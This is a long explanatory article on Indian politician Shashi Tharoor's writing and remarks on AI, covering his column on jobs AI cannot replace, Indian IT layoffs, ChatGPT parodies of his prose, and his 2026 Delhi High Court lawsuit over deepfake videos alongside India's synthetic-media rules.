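# Shashi Tharoor on AI's social effects and India's AI policy

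## Who Shashi Tharoor is and where he has addressed AI

Shashi Tharoor (born 1956) is an Indian politician, author and former United Nations official. He represents Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of the southern state of Kerala, in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's Parliament. His party, the Indian National Congress, has been in opposition nationally since 2014. Artificial intelligence is a minor but growing subject for him. In 2026 he wrote a comic column about the jobs AI will not replace, went to an international AI summit in New Delhi to speak, sued over fake videos of himself and proposed an AI system to help run Kerala's government.

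### Career

Tharoor approaches AI as a generalist. According to *Shashi Tharoor*, his author page at the Indian news site ThePrint, he studied history at St Stephen's College in Delhi and international relations at Tufts University in the United States. He then worked at the UN from 1978 to 2007. For the last five years he was Under-Secretary-General for Communications and Public Information, in charge of the department that handles the UN's press work, publications and websites. India nominated him for Secretary-General in 2006, and he came second to Ban Ki-moon of South Korea.

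He won Thiruvananthapuram for Congress in 2009 and has held it at three elections since. While Congress governed, he was twice a minister of state (a junior minister), first for external affairs in 2009–10 and then for human resource development, which included education, from 2012 to 2014. Accounts of him sometimes overstate the first post. News Arena's *Tharoor moves HC over his AI deepfake videos* (2026) reports that his own lawyer described him to the Delhi High Court in May 2026 as a former external affairs minister, but he never headed that ministry.

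Tharoor's parliamentary committee work has more to do with AI than either of his ministerial jobs. From 2019 to 2022 he chaired the standing committee on information technology, which oversees the ministry behind India's rules on data protection and online platforms. Standing committees are permanent cross-party committees of India's Parliament, and opposition MPs chair some of them. They examine ministries and report on them but cannot make law. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI-written text to a mass public, on 30 November 2022, some weeks after his term ended. His most direct official influence over technology policy therefore came before the products he now writes about.

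He has chaired the committee on external affairs since September 2024 and also led it from 2014 to 2019. News Arena named him as the current chair in May 2026. The post involves AI mainly through diplomacy. His lawyer also raised it in his lawsuit over deepfakes (AI-made audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not), arguing that foreign states could misuse fake statements attributed to a man in that position.

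Tharoor would probably put his writing ahead of all these offices. In *The Literary Journeys of Shashi Tharoor* (2021), an admiring piece on shashitharoor.in, a friend from the publishing trade counted twenty-one books. They include *The Great Indian Novel* (1989), a satire that retells modern Indian history through the epic Mahabharata, and *An Era of Darkness* (2016), a history of British rule that sold a quarter of a million copies in hardback. The piece quotes Tharoor as saying that he expects to be a former MP one day, but "I hope never to be a former writer." Because writing matters so much to him, he has a personal stake in software that can produce passable prose.

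### A Congress MP who departs from Congress

Tharoor is an opposition politician, but his party's position doesn't reliably indicate his own. He belonged to the G23, a group of senior Congress figures who demanded internal elections and reform. In 2022 he ran for party president against Mallikarjun Kharge, whom the Gandhi family favoured. Kharge won 84.14% of the delegates' votes and Tharoor 11.4%, or 1,072 votes, according to Mathrubhumi English. Several G23 members later left the party, but Tharoor stayed and now sits on the Congress Working Committee, the party's top executive body.

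A dispute over Kerala's economy in February 2025 is the clearest example of how this works in practice. The Left Democratic Front, an alliance led by the Communist Party of India (Marxist), then governed the state, and the rival United Democratic Front, led by Congress, was in opposition. In *Changing Kerala*, a column for The New Indian Express of 14 February, Tharoor (2025) returned to an image from his 2007 book of the Indian economy as a lumbering old elephant. He argued that Kerala was starting to stand out as a model of innovation and sustainable growth.

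A News Minute report, republished by Newslaundry, describes the passages that caused the trouble. Tharoor cited the 2024 Global Startup Ecosystem Report for a compound annual growth rate of 254 percent in Kerala's start-up sector, which he called phenomenal. At that rate the sector would grow to about three and a half times its size each year, which is only possible from a small base, so the figure is weak evidence about the state's economy as a whole. He credited the communist-led government with the change, though he also needled it by writing that the communists had understood that prosperity lay in capitalism and enterprise rather than in "red flags, strikes, and agitations". He also wrote that Kerala had a long way to go, and mentioned investors who had killed themselves after losing their savings to labour trouble, political hostility or bureaucratic obstruction.

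His own side was furious anyway. P. K. Kunhalikutty, a former industries minister from the Indian Union Muslim League, a Congress ally, replied that the United Democratic Front's policies had built the state's industry, and pointed to KINFRA, its industrial infrastructure corporation. V. D. Satheesan, the Congress leader of the opposition in the state, disputed the data. He said the industries minister's claim of 300,000 new enterprises would mean at least 2,000 in every constituency, and that bakeries and small shops do not count as industries. That is a fair objection to the minister's total, but it doesn't address the start-up figure. The Congress newspaper in Kerala, Veekshanam, ran an editorial against Tharoor, while the governing communists welcomed what he had written.

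Tharoor replied on Facebook on 16 February in Malayalam, the state's language. He found the controversy a little surprising, asked people to read the column before commenting, and said it contained nothing about party politics. That last claim is hard to accept in full, because a Congress MP who praises a rival government about a year before a state election helps it, whether or not he means to. The column was not a slip either, since he had offered the same praise a month earlier in a speech for the Cochin Chamber of Commerce and Industry, as reported in The Malabar Journal's *Tharoor says Kerala a model of economic innovation* (2025).

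The episode matters for AI because two of his critics later became senior ministers in Kerala. The United Democratic Front took power in May 2026, with Satheesan as chief minister. On 20 May the new government created India's first cabinet-level AI portfolio and gave it to Kunhalikutty, according to The Logical Indian's *Kerala Becomes First Indian State To Launch Dedicated Artificial Intelligence Ministry* (2026). He also holds industries, commerce and IT, according to ThePrint's *Governance must change with AI era, says Minister* (2026), published that August. The same month Tharoor set out his plan for AI in Kerala's administration, covered in Business Today's *‘Digital nervous system’* (2026). Satheesan and Kunhalikutty were the ministers best placed to take the plan up, but both had attacked his column eighteen months before, which weakened the advantage he should have had from his alliance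 running the state.

Tharoor has also broken with his party over AI. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and both Kharge and Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the Lok Sabha, criticised how the government had organised it. Tharoor defended the event on 20 February, before his own address there, and dismissed the lapses as "small errors". An IANS report in Lokmat Times, *Tharoor breaks ranks, backs India's AI summit* (2026), called this a rare divergence from the party line, though such divergence seems less rare after the Kerala row.

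### His writing and speeches on AI

Much of Tharoor's commentary on AI is about generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing material. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns which words tend to follow others by training on a huge amount of text, then writes its answer a small piece at a time. Related methods trained on recordings can imitate a particular person's face and voice.

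His Kerala proposal is for a governance dashboard, a screen that combines live data from government departments and flags problems for officials. Such a system can work without generating text or images.

Tharoor has devoted one column in a national magazine to AI, but it has two titles and is easy to count twice. The Week ran the same text online as *The human touch* (2026), with a web address dated 3 January, and in print as *The last jobs standing* (Tharoor, 2026), in the issue of 11 January. A second column, *Reimagining Governance* (2026), which the aggregator QOSHE carries from Mathrubhumi English, discusses technology in public administration and never mentions AI. It is relevant only because it covered much of the same ground as the Kerala plan six months earlier.

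| Date | Outlet or venue | Title | Genre | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2026 (online 3 January) | The Week | "The last jobs standing"; online, "The human touch: Five surprising jobs that AI can't replace" | Comic column | Which jobs will survive AI |
| 15 February 2026 | Mathrubhumi English, via QOSHE | "Reimagining Governance" | Policy column | Technology in government, without naming AI |
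| 20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi; remarks in Lokmat Times | None reported | Remarks to the press, then a speech | The summit and India's role in AI |
| 8 May 2026 | Delhi High Court, reported by News Arena | Lawsuit | Court filing | Deepfakes of Tharoor |
| 8 August 2026 (date of report) | Business Today | "Digital nervous system" (the outlet's headline) | Policy proposal | AI in Kerala's administration |

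These sources vary in how reliably they show what Tharoor thinks. The two columns give his own words in full. IANS reported only what he said before the summit, so the speech can't yet be used as evidence of his views. A lawyer wrote the court filing to win an order. SuperKalam, a site for candidates preparing for India's civil service examination, has a detailed summary of an article on the same scheme as the Kerala plan, but doesn't name the author or newspaper. The summary matches the plan closely enough that the article is probably Tharoor's.

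Video needs even more caution. Tharoor said in his lawsuit that he discovered a campaign of fabricated clips in or around March 2026, and his lawyer told the court that the clips kept resurfacing after the authorities had taken several down. An unsourced clip of Tharoor is therefore very weak evidence of what he said until an established outlet confirms it.

Tharoor's writing on AI is a small part of what he publishes. The Week's index of his columns, *Shashi Tharoor*, lists fifteen between January 2025 and February 2026. Five have Donald Trump in the title and one is about AI. The rest cover subjects including Kashmir's tourist trade, the imposition of Hindi and newly invented words for old feelings. He also writes for other Indian outlets, including ThePrint, which had 81 posts under his name by August 2026. The pieces in NDTV's *Shashi Tharoor* from late November 2025 include one on the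 Pakistani politician Imran Khan and another on a friend's decision to end his life.

His main international platform is Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world and has published him since 2002. Project Syndicate's *Shashi Tharoor* gave his total as 202 commentaries in April 2025, when the latest was about a divide between India's north and south. Five others, from September 2024 to January 2025, dealt with overwork, the frequency of Indian elections, the truce with China, emigration to the United States and Indians in Trump's movement. Three from early 2024 dealt with Pakistan, the Maldives and the state of Indian democracy. None of the nine is about AI. The closest is the September 2024 column on overwork, which is about toxic office culture. Nine out of 202 is a small sample, and an older or more recent column on AI may well exist. But every dated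 item on AI that can be attributed to him comes from an Indian outlet, an Indian court or a summit in Delhi. He has made his case on AI mostly in the Indian press, to Indian readers, many of them his own voters.

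## Which work and writing Tharoor thinks AI cannot replace

"The last jobs standing", Tharoor's column in The Week of 11 January 2026, is a comic piece of about 600 words rather than a labour-market forecast. It opens with AI advancing on employment "like a caffeinated HR manager" and names five jobs that Tharoor thinks are safe.

He starts with the practitioner of ayurvedic massage, a traditional Indian treatment for which Kerala is well known. He writes that a robot can't match a thumb trained on decades of Kerala's backs, however many sensors it has. AI may know a client's dosha (their bodily type in Ayurveda), "but it doesn't know your pain-points". He thinks cabin crew are safe because they can calm a screaming toddler and defuse a marital spat while serving reheated palak paneer. The shop assistant knows which detergent removes turmeric stains and can read the face of a customer who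 claims to be just browsing. The Man Friday, an all-purpose aide, anticipates the boss's moods and makes a half-eaten samosa disappear before a Zoom call. AI can draft a parliamentarian's bills, but Tharoor doubts that it can master the walkout or the theatrical tearing of papers.

He then concedes three jobs to machines. He says chauffeurs may be replaced once driverless cars can cope with Delhi's traffic, and bank tellers are already halfway to obsolescence. He jokes that a robot wedding priest would never mispronounce a name and might offer the couple a compatibility score with an upgrade to premium blessings. His tone changes near the end, where he regrets the loss of the quirks and improvisations in human work and concludes that jobs requiring "touch, trust and tact" will remain.

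### The argument under the jokes

Without the samosas, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some work depends on touch, tact or local knowledge.
2. AI lacks these.
3. So that work will survive.

The argument that AI cannot replace a worker is more convincing for massage, which depends on touch, than for shop assistants. Much of a shop assistant's job is fetching, scanning and restocking, and many people buy detergent online without anyone reading their expressions.

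AI may lack some of these qualities but not others. A language model has no hands, so replacing a masseur would take a capable robot as well as capable software. Tharoor gives no reason why such a robot could never learn the right pressure. Masseurs' low prices in India may protect their jobs for longer than the difficulty of imitating their touch.

Tact looks less secure. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, a New Indian Express column from October, pointed to bots that call customers and close loans at the lender Bajaj Finance. Selling a loan over the phone takes some tact, though a passable imitation may be enough for the lender. Dealing with a toddler on a flight is much harder.

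Tharoor doesn't seem to believe his own premise about local knowledge. His chauffeur knows which potholes to avoid and which radio station soothes the passenger, yet he expects AI to replace the chauffeur anyway. The priest belongs on the safe list by the column's own standard, because many couples presumably want a particular human being to marry them.

Tharoor makes a better argument in his last paragraph, where he writes of roles in which "the human presence is not a feature but the product". This could hold even if a machine did the work equally well, just as people pay to hear live music they could stream for almost nothing. The argument also covers the parliamentarian, since voters elect a person to represent them. But it makes these jobs depend on whether customers will pay extra for a human, and most people buying detergent want a low price.

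Even if AI never acquires tact, it could still put a politician's Man Friday out of work, because only some of his tasks need tact. Aiyar says AI takes over tasks first "and jobs follow". That is too strong as a general rule, since a cheaper service can attract more customers and so create work. But if software took over the calendar, letters and travel bookings, leaving aides to handle only the politician's moods and samosas, one aide might be able to serve three politicians. The occupation would survive, but two of the three aides would lose their jobs.

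EGROW Foundation, an Indian think-tank, has estimated the risk of automation by sector. It puts retail and commerce, which employs about 50 million people, at 60–70%, and finance and banking at 55–68%. Tharoor calls shop assistants safe and considers bank tellers replaceable, but by these estimates shop assistants work in the slightly riskier sector. Domestic and informal work, which probably includes many masseurs and personal aides, employs about 150 million people and is at 40–55%. These are broad estimates for whole sectors, and a risk of automation is not a forecast of job losses. They do suggest that a job isn't necessarily safe because it involves personal service.

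### Whether enough good jobs survive

India's chief economic adviser said in February 2026 that the country needs about 8 million new jobs a year. Even if Tharoor is right about all the work on his list, there may be too few of those jobs to meet much of that need, since the Lok Sabha, for example, has only 543 seats.

Some forecasts support his instinct about which work will last. Times of Better India's *Can India turn AI threat into its next IT boom?* predicts growth in delivery and logistics, where machines cannot easily replace people, and in tourism and hospitality, with demand for chefs, guides and frontline staff. But it presents the delivery jobs as openings for low-skilled workers, so an engineering graduate who took one would not be doing the work they had trained for.

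Tharoor had written about those graduates two months before the comic column, in a piece for The Hindu on 4 November 2025 called "India's IT dream is at a crossroads". Business Today's *Shashi Tharoor warns of ‘IT apocalypse’* (2025) quotes it at length. He cited an industry estimate that put nearly 500,000 IT jobs at risk by the end of the fiscal year in March 2026. The cuts would fall mainly on middle and senior managers, delivery roles and developers. For decades Indian firms had hired engineers by the thousand, taught them basic coding and put them to work for foreign clients. Tharoor called that model "obsolete" and said clients now wanted "fewer people who can do more". He named cautious spending in the United States and Europe as a cause alongside AI.

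One of Tharoor's main examples overstates the layoffs at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest private employer. He described a "decision" by the company to cut about 3.2% of its workforce. Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) reports that headcount fell by 3.2%, or 19,755 people, in the quarter to September 2025, but that figure includes people who left voluntarily.

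The evidence from 2026 looks more like slow shrinkage than an apocalypse. TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro lost a net 9,100 people between April and June, after adding staff in the same quarter of 2025, according to NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*. Smaller firms may have done worse, but 9,100 is nowhere near 500,000, and "at risk" is so loose that almost no outcome could refute it. His broader claim about the business model has held up better. The broker Zerodha quotes HCL's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, as saying that revenue had grown 4–5% over the last couple of years while headcount had not.

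It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion said that job growth in Indian IT services had disappeared over the previous three years, but had begun to falter around 2016–17. That was years before ChatGPT, so something else caused the initial slowdown.

Other evidence is more encouraging about jobs. Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026), published in September, judged the first effects of AI on employment to be positive and found no sign yet of people becoming unemployable. In People Matters' *AI Impact Summit*, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, says "Do not expect a massive negative impact of AI on jobs". The government's Press Information Bureau presents AI as an opportunity for India, with fast-rising demand for AI skills. Mohit Joshi, who runs the IT firm Tech Mahindra,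 also doubts that an apocalypse is coming, according to Ahmed (2026), in *An AI jobs apocalypse?*. Officials at their own AI summit and the head of an IT company have good reason to sound calm, so employment figures should count for more than their assurances. Both sides could be right, since AI might create jobs across the world economy and still hurt an Indian industry that grew by selling routine coding.

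Tharoor (2026) made a hopeful case of his own in *Can India become the world's innovation capital?*, a Project Syndicate column and a rare instance of his discussing AI for readers abroad. He praised the "global capability centres" that multinationals run in India, which began as cheap back offices and now design products. He counted more than 1,800 of them, employing nearly two million professionals whose work pays far more than traditional service jobs. He also wrote that nearly 60% of the centres were investing heavily in agentic AI, software that carries out complex tasks by itself. He did not discuss how that might affect the two million jobs, which is odd given what he had written about software engineers five months earlier. After two decades of growth, the centres employ only about as many people as India needs to find new work for every three months.

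### Reskilling, severance and inequality

His main remedy is education. At a conference in July 2025, reported by The Week (2025), he said that AI and automation would transform jobs and that children taught by rote would be unprepared. He was fairly cheerful about job insecurity, saying "Stable careers, as we once understood them, are a thing of the past" and describing young Indians as more entrepreneurial and less tied to a single employer. By November he was writing about mid-career engineers for whom this instability meant losing their salaries.

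The Hindu column recommended that engineering colleges teach AI, cloud computing and product thinking. The Project Syndicate column also proposed incentives for companies to train people at scale. These proposals are sensible but limited, and TCS is an awkward example for them. According to Vision IAS's *India’s IT dream is at a crossroads* (2025), a summary of the Hindu column for civil service candidates, the company had trained more than 550,000 employees in basic AI skills. Its total headcount had just fallen below 600,000. If nearly every employee has the training, it can't do much to protect any one of them. Retraining also helps people compete for vacancies but doesn't necessarily create any.

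Tharoor's most concrete idea is that the government consider making IT companies pay six to nine months' salary as severance in mass layoffs. The proposal appears in SuperKalam's *India's IT dream is at a crossroads* (2025), another summary of the column. Vision IAS adds that he thought severance alone was insufficient and wanted retraining subsidies, help with changing careers and mental health support.

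A payment of that size would make a real difference to a family. But it would apply only to mass layoffs, so a company that leaves posts empty or waits for people to resign would owe nothing. Tharoor himself expected many of the cuts to come from posts that "quietly remain unfunded without triggering headlines".

Layoffs are a current concern in Tharoor's own state, Kerala. In July, Onmanorama (2026) reported that labour groups had complained that India's new labour code made it easier to cut staff at companies with fewer than 300 workers, a category that includes most of Kerala's IT firms. Bindu Krishna, the labour minister in the Congress-led state government, agreed that parts of the code did not adequately protect employees from such layoffs.

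Tharoor has said less about inequality, and mostly about inequality between places. He wants subsidies and infrastructure for smaller cities, including Thiruvananthapuram, so that high-value work spreads beyond Bengaluru and Delhi. That would do little for people outside the IT industry, which, according to Vision IAS's summary, produces about 7% of India's GDP with about 1% of the country's workforce.

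### ChatGPT's imitations of Tharoor

Joshi told Ahmed that he keeps telling his children that the ability to read and write well "will never go away". Tharoor is a prolific author, but he is not known to have argued the same at length. His known views on AI prose come from a few short replies, most of them jokes, and in the comic column he accepts without argument that AI can write sonnets.

In January 2023, some weeks after ChatGPT's release, a Twitter user asked it to explain a day's absence from work, due to "not feeling the vibes", in Tharoor's style. NDTV quoted the result, which regretted that "the vibes are a fickle mistress" and bade colleagues farewell. Tharoor's answer appears in The Quint's *Shashi Tharoor Reacts To Man Asking AI Bot To Write Leave*: "Hilarious. But I really can't see myself writing anything so jejune!" (The word means naive or simplistic.)

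That October, another user asked ChatGPT how Tharoor would write "approved". India TV (2023) covered the exchange on the 8th. ChatGPT produced a 42-word sentence in which the proposition had "garnered the imprimatur of the relevant authorities". Tharoor was less amused this time. "Awful," he replied, according to NDTV's *Man Asks ChatGPT To Write 'Approved' In Shashi Tharoor Style*. "Ask any bureaucrat who has sent me a file. I write 'approved'!"

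This is the better of the two criticisms. ChatGPT had copied Tharoor's long words and formality without his judgement about when to use them. He will use "jejune" in a tweet, partly for the fun of sending people to the dictionary, but a civil servant waiting for a decision needs only one word. The chatbot was probably imitating his public reputation as much as his prose, since jokes about his vocabulary are common online.

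The episodes show that ChatGPT produced a caricature when given a one-line request for Tharoor's style, and that he recognised it as one. They don't show that the 2023 software was incapable of plain prose, because both users wanted a joke, and nobody would have shared the plain, accurate answer "approved".

They are very weak evidence about AI now. The software is more than three years old, each user posted a single amusing result, and the only judge was Tharoor himself. IISc's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* describes a talk at the Indian Institute of Science in which the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty discussed a better test. Readers preferred the AI's writing to that of expert human writers. Training a model on an author's books is a much more serious attempt at imitation than naming the author in a prompt, and Tharoor's books would supply plenty of material.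 But readers who prefer a passage are judging how it reads. Their preference doesn't show whether the software can pick a point worth arguing or recognize when a single word is enough.

Tharoor's later remarks are mixed. In February 2024, an AI replica of him interviewed him at a literary festival in Thiruvananthapuram, an event that BOOM's *Deepfake Watch 3* also describes. According to Deccan Herald's *When Shashi Tharoor met his AI doppelgänger*, he called it "Just amazing!" but worried about misuse. The article carries a notice that a generative AI tool wrote it and staff edited it, so the quotation is safer evidence than the paraphrases of his feelings.

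Two years later he dismissed a fake news clip of himself as "not even very good. Neither my language nor my voice", as Onmanorama (2026) reported. He had also judged an imitation by its language in 2023. But within three months of dismissing the clip, he asked the Delhi High Court to protect his manner of speaking, which suggests that not everyone could hear the difference.

Tharoor does use software to write, at least for small things. In July 2025, followers mocked the phrase "asking inevitable question" in his post about a question from a schoolchild in Kochi. He replied that he had dictated the post in haste and the transcription software had turned "asked an" into "asking", The Week (2025) reported. He offered a "mea culpa" for failing to proofread it.

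## Deepfakes, misinformation and control of one's own voice

The ChatGPT imitations of 2023 were jokes that nobody took for Tharoor's own words. The videos that spread from about March 2026 looked like real footage of him praising Pakistan's diplomacy. Tharoor went to the Delhi High Court, which gave him broad control over AI copies of his face, his voice and even his vocabulary. Less than two months later, another judge of the same court gave a different politician much less control over such copies.

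If a newspaper misquotes a politician, someone can usually check the quote against a recording, but with a deepfake the recording itself is false. Defamation is a false statement, in text or video, that damages someone's reputation. Satire also puts invented words into people's mouths, but it depends on the audience getting the joke. A deepfake can be satire, defamation, both or neither.

Personality rights are a person's legal control over the use of their name, face, voice and other identifying traits. A typical violation is an advertisement that uses a film star's face without permission. No Indian statute sets out these rights. Judges have derived them from the constitution's protections for expression and personal liberty, and from older legal wrongs such as passing off, which means misleading people into thinking that someone is behind a product.

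The boundary between personality rights and defamation is unsettled. "There is a thin line between defamation and personality rights," Justice Jyoti Singh said in July 2026, according to ANI's *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026). The distinction matters because courts are reluctant to ban an alleged libel before trial. A politician may get an order much more easily if he can sue over the use of his face rather than over the claims in a video.

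### The fake clips and the lawsuit

The Delhi High Court's order in *Shashi Tharoor v. Ashok Kumar* (2026) gives the fullest account of the case. Ashok Kumar is the name Indian courts use for an unknown defendant, like John Doe. Tharoor's lawyers said the fakes had him say that "Pakistan is faring much better diplomatically than India" and call Pakistan's strategy "absolute brilliance". He wrote to the IT ministry and the Delhi police on 2 April, asking for action.

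By the time of the suit, India Today, the Press Trust of India and a fact-checking agency called D-Intent Data had debunked the videos, but they kept circulating. Fact-checks do not remove a video, and they reach only the people who read them. The News Minute's *Delhi HC to pass interim order on Shashi Tharoor’s plea* reports that Tharoor's senior counsel, Amit Sibal, told the court identical copies kept appearing at new addresses after takedowns and many viewers still thought the clips were real. The lawyers also said the fakes had fooled foreign journalists and the "political establishment". The order does not identify anyone who was fooled or give viewing figures, so the extent of the deception is unclear.

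At the hearing on 8 May, Sibal stressed that his client, Tharoor, was a person defending his good name, unlike a company guarding a trademark, according to NewsX's *Deepfakes Of Shashi Tharoor Praising Pakistan Go Viral, Court Passes Big Order* (2026). He then argued that the clips also hurt India's standing abroad, because Tharoor's statements on foreign policy carry weight. This explains why the fakes mattered, but damage to India is not an injury to Tharoor, and a private citizen could not make the same argument.

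The suit sought 20,005,000 rupees in damages for lost reputation and goodwill, along with a permanent ban on such fakes. It named X, Meta, the IT ministry and the telecommunications department as defendants alongside the unknown creators.

His lawyers also called the fakes a deliberate attempt to damage his patriotic credentials and interfere with the Kerala election, for which he had been campaigning in March and early April. That may be true, but nobody had identified the creators, so their motive was a guess. Tharoor's alliance won the election, though the clips could still have lost it votes.

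### What Justice Pushkarna ordered

Justice Mini Pushkarna made her interim order (a temporary direction before the case is decided) on Friday 8 May 2026. Asianet Newsable carried an agency report that said she made it on Saturday, but the order is dated Friday.

She told X to take down one link immediately. Meta said it had disabled the listed Instagram links that morning, and she told it to keep them disabled. Sibal pointed out that those links had still been working the evening before. Complaints had gone on for five weeks, and the approaching hearing apparently prompted Meta to act.

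Both companies had three weeks to give Tharoor the information they held about the uploaders, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and login records. These details could matter more than the takedowns if they lead to a real person, but an uploader who used a false name and a disposable phone number may remain unidentified.

Sibal also wanted protection against future uploads. The judge allowed Tharoor to send any similar fakes he found to the companies' lawyers. If a company objects, it must tell him, and he can go back to court. She set no deadline for removing these reposts. In another case that year, over deepfakes of a religious leader, the court gave platforms 48 hours from a complaint to remove them, according to Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Grants Interim Injunction Against AI-Generated Deepfake Videos*.

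The order also bars the unknown creators from using AI "or any other technology" to make fakes that copy Tharoor's persona for a commercial, political or malicious purpose. It lists five protected traits:

- his name
- his likeness and image
- his voice
- his "signature oratorical cadence" and manner of speaking
- his "highly refined vocabulary"

The protection of Tharoor's vocabulary is the strangest of these, since anyone may use the word "jejune". The order protects his vocabulary only against use in synthetic media, so a columnist may still write like him. But the reasoning is much broader than the direction. Justice Pushkarna wrote that Tharoor has "exclusive control" over his personality and that nobody may imitate any facet of it without his consent. Read literally, that would also bar impressionists from imitating him without permission.

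The court listed the case for 13 July before the Joint Registrar, an official who handles procedural steps, and for 13 October before a judge. No known report says what happened on either date, and no final ruling has come to light. The court's directions ran only until the next hearing, so they are still in force only if the court extended them. A full decision could take years. The actor Amitabh Bachchan sued over his personality rights in 2022 and got his permanent order in November 2026, as Jha reported in *Delhi High Court passes permanent injunction in Amitabh Bachchan's personality rights suit*.

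### Raghav Chadha and the limits of the remedy

Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house for Punjab, made a similar complaint but got a very different answer. He left the Aam Aadmi Party for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and then, according to his suit, became the target of malicious deepfakes from April 2026. His application in the Delhi High Court case *Raghav Chadha v. Ashok Kumar* (2026) listed the same five traits as Tharoor's order, in the same sequence, including "highly refined vocabulary". The phrase suits Tharoor's public image, but its appearance in Chadha's application makes it look more like part of a lawyer's template.

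Justice Subramonium Prasad at first thought the suit had nothing to do with personality rights. He wrote that a plaintiff had to show that the use of his identity would confuse people into thinking he had endorsed something. Chadha's counsel then dropped that part of the case and relied on defamation alone.

Justice Prasad therefore applied the stricter rules for banning a libel before trial. He cited a 2024 Supreme Court judgment under which a court should not normally restrain publication without hearing the other side unless the material is malicious or "palpably false". He also held that public figures must put up with more than other people. He found that most of the 52 items before him were satire about Chadha's political decisions. On 1 July he ordered that six explicit and vulgar items be removed and the accounts behind them disclosed, and left the other 46 online.

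The facts explain much of the difference. The clips of Tharoor falsely attributed a foreign policy position to him, and at least some viewers seem to have believed them, whereas most of the Chadha material mocked a real decision to change parties. Tharoor would probably have got his clips removed under Justice Prasad's approach too, since they were palpably false and harmful to an Indian politician. It would have been harder for him to win control of his cadence and vocabulary, but he didn't need that to get a few fake videos removed.

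Other judges have since tried to narrow these claims. In August, in a suit by the online educator Alakh Pandey, the court warned against using personality rights to suppress caricature or parody, Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody*. On 28 September, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani chose three suits to settle what personality rights cover, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together*. Tharoor's suit is not one of them, but the outcome could affect it.

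Gautam Bhatia, a lawyer advising the court in those cases, argues that freestanding personality claims threaten free speech when they come with broad orders against unknown people (Thapliyal, 2026, *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*). Tharoor's order has much of what Bhatia objects to, although Tharoor also pleaded privacy, passing off, identity theft and forgery.

The court's decisions have been mixed, however. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* that in October another judge, Vikas Mahajan, protected the actor and BJP MP against deepfakes and false quotes. Protection against false quotes brings personality rights close to covering ordinary misquotation, for which the usual remedy has been a correction.

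### India's rules on synthetic media

Amendments tightening India's Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026, shortly before the clips of Tharoor appeared. They cover AI-made or altered audio, images and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event, and exempt routine editing. Their definition excludes text, so it would not cover ChatGPT's imitations of Tharoor's prose.

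Services that let users make synthetic material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent marker that helps trace its origin. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is. Some material, including deceptive depictions of real people, is unlawful even with a label.

The amendments also shortened the deadlines for removing content. An intermediary, a service such as X or Instagram that carries other people's posts, has three hours to act on a court order or a valid government notice, down from 36. If a person complains of being impersonated, including with morphed images, the intermediary has two hours, down from 24. On paper, Tharoor can therefore get a repost removed faster by complaining under the rules than by using the procedure in his court order.

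The rules work best against people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Someone running a disinformation campaign will not declare that a video is fake, and can use software that adds no label. Sibal said Tharoor's complaints under the rules had not stopped the clips from reappearing. More than four months after the amendments took effect, Justice Prasad still thought judges had to examine such complaints themselves until stringent legislation covered most of this content.

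### Four hard cases

The court order in Tharoor's case has no exception for labels or satire, and it covers any "political" purpose. It could therefore apply to a comedian's AI video of Tharoor even if the video were labelled as parody, which would satisfy one part of the IT rules. In another personality suit, the Delhi High Court required a separate action over videos that openly identified themselves as parody, because their makers would have different defences. That seems a much better approach, since a viewer who knows the video is a joke has not been deceived about what Tharoor said. The concern is also practical, since an earlier order for the actor Vishnu Manchu covered memes, criticism and even trolling, according to SpicyIP's *A Course Correction That Wasn't* (2026).

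A mimic who does Tharoor's accent on stage is probably safe, because the direction concerns synthetic media. A mimic who records the impression and dubs it over real footage of Tharoor is at greater risk, because the result could be a "morphed video" made with "any other technology", even if no AI was involved. This seems right if the video passes as genuine, because viewers are equally misled whether the voice comes from a person or a machine.

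Speed is a harder problem. Tharoor got his order 36 days after he wrote to the ministry and the police, and Kerala had already voted by then. His lawyers said the clips were also spreading on WhatsApp, where blocking an Instagram link does not remove copies people have already forwarded. The volume can also be very large. Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Delhi High Court Refuses Blanket Takedown Order* that the actor Janhvi Kapoor asked for the removal of 6,884 links and that the court refused a blanket order. Faster removal is also risky, because a politician could report a genuine but embarrassing recording as a deepfake, and a platform with two hours to decide may simply delete it. The procedure in Tharoor's order at least allows the company to object.

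Tharoor had a senior advocate and eight other lawyers, but some people can't afford to sue. The judge reasoned that Tharoor has personality rights because he is a "respected and recognised public figure", which would not help a schoolteacher whose neighbour clones her voice. Bhatia told Justice Bhambhani that fame should matter when a claim is about the commercial value of someone's image, but that claims based on privacy, dignity or defamation should work the same way for everyone. The teacher could use the two-hour complaint procedure without a lawyer. If the platform ignored her or the video kept returning, she would need the kind of legal help Tharoor could afford.

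### What Tharoor himself has said

Tharoor's lawyers made the arguments about algorithms, election interference and India's standing. This is easy to miss in news reports because Sibal spoke as his client in court ("What I say matters"), and Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court protects Shashi Tharoor's personality rights, blocks deepfakes praising Pakistan* attributes to Tharoor a passage from the suit about how realistic the forgery was.

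Tharoor's own known remarks are few and short. He worried about misuse after meeting his AI replica in 2024. In early 2026 he dismissed a fake news clip as a poor imitation, which fits poorly with his lawyers' description of "hyper-realistic" forgeries, though he may have been talking about a different clip. He can also spot a fake of himself more easily than someone scrolling past it on a phone can.

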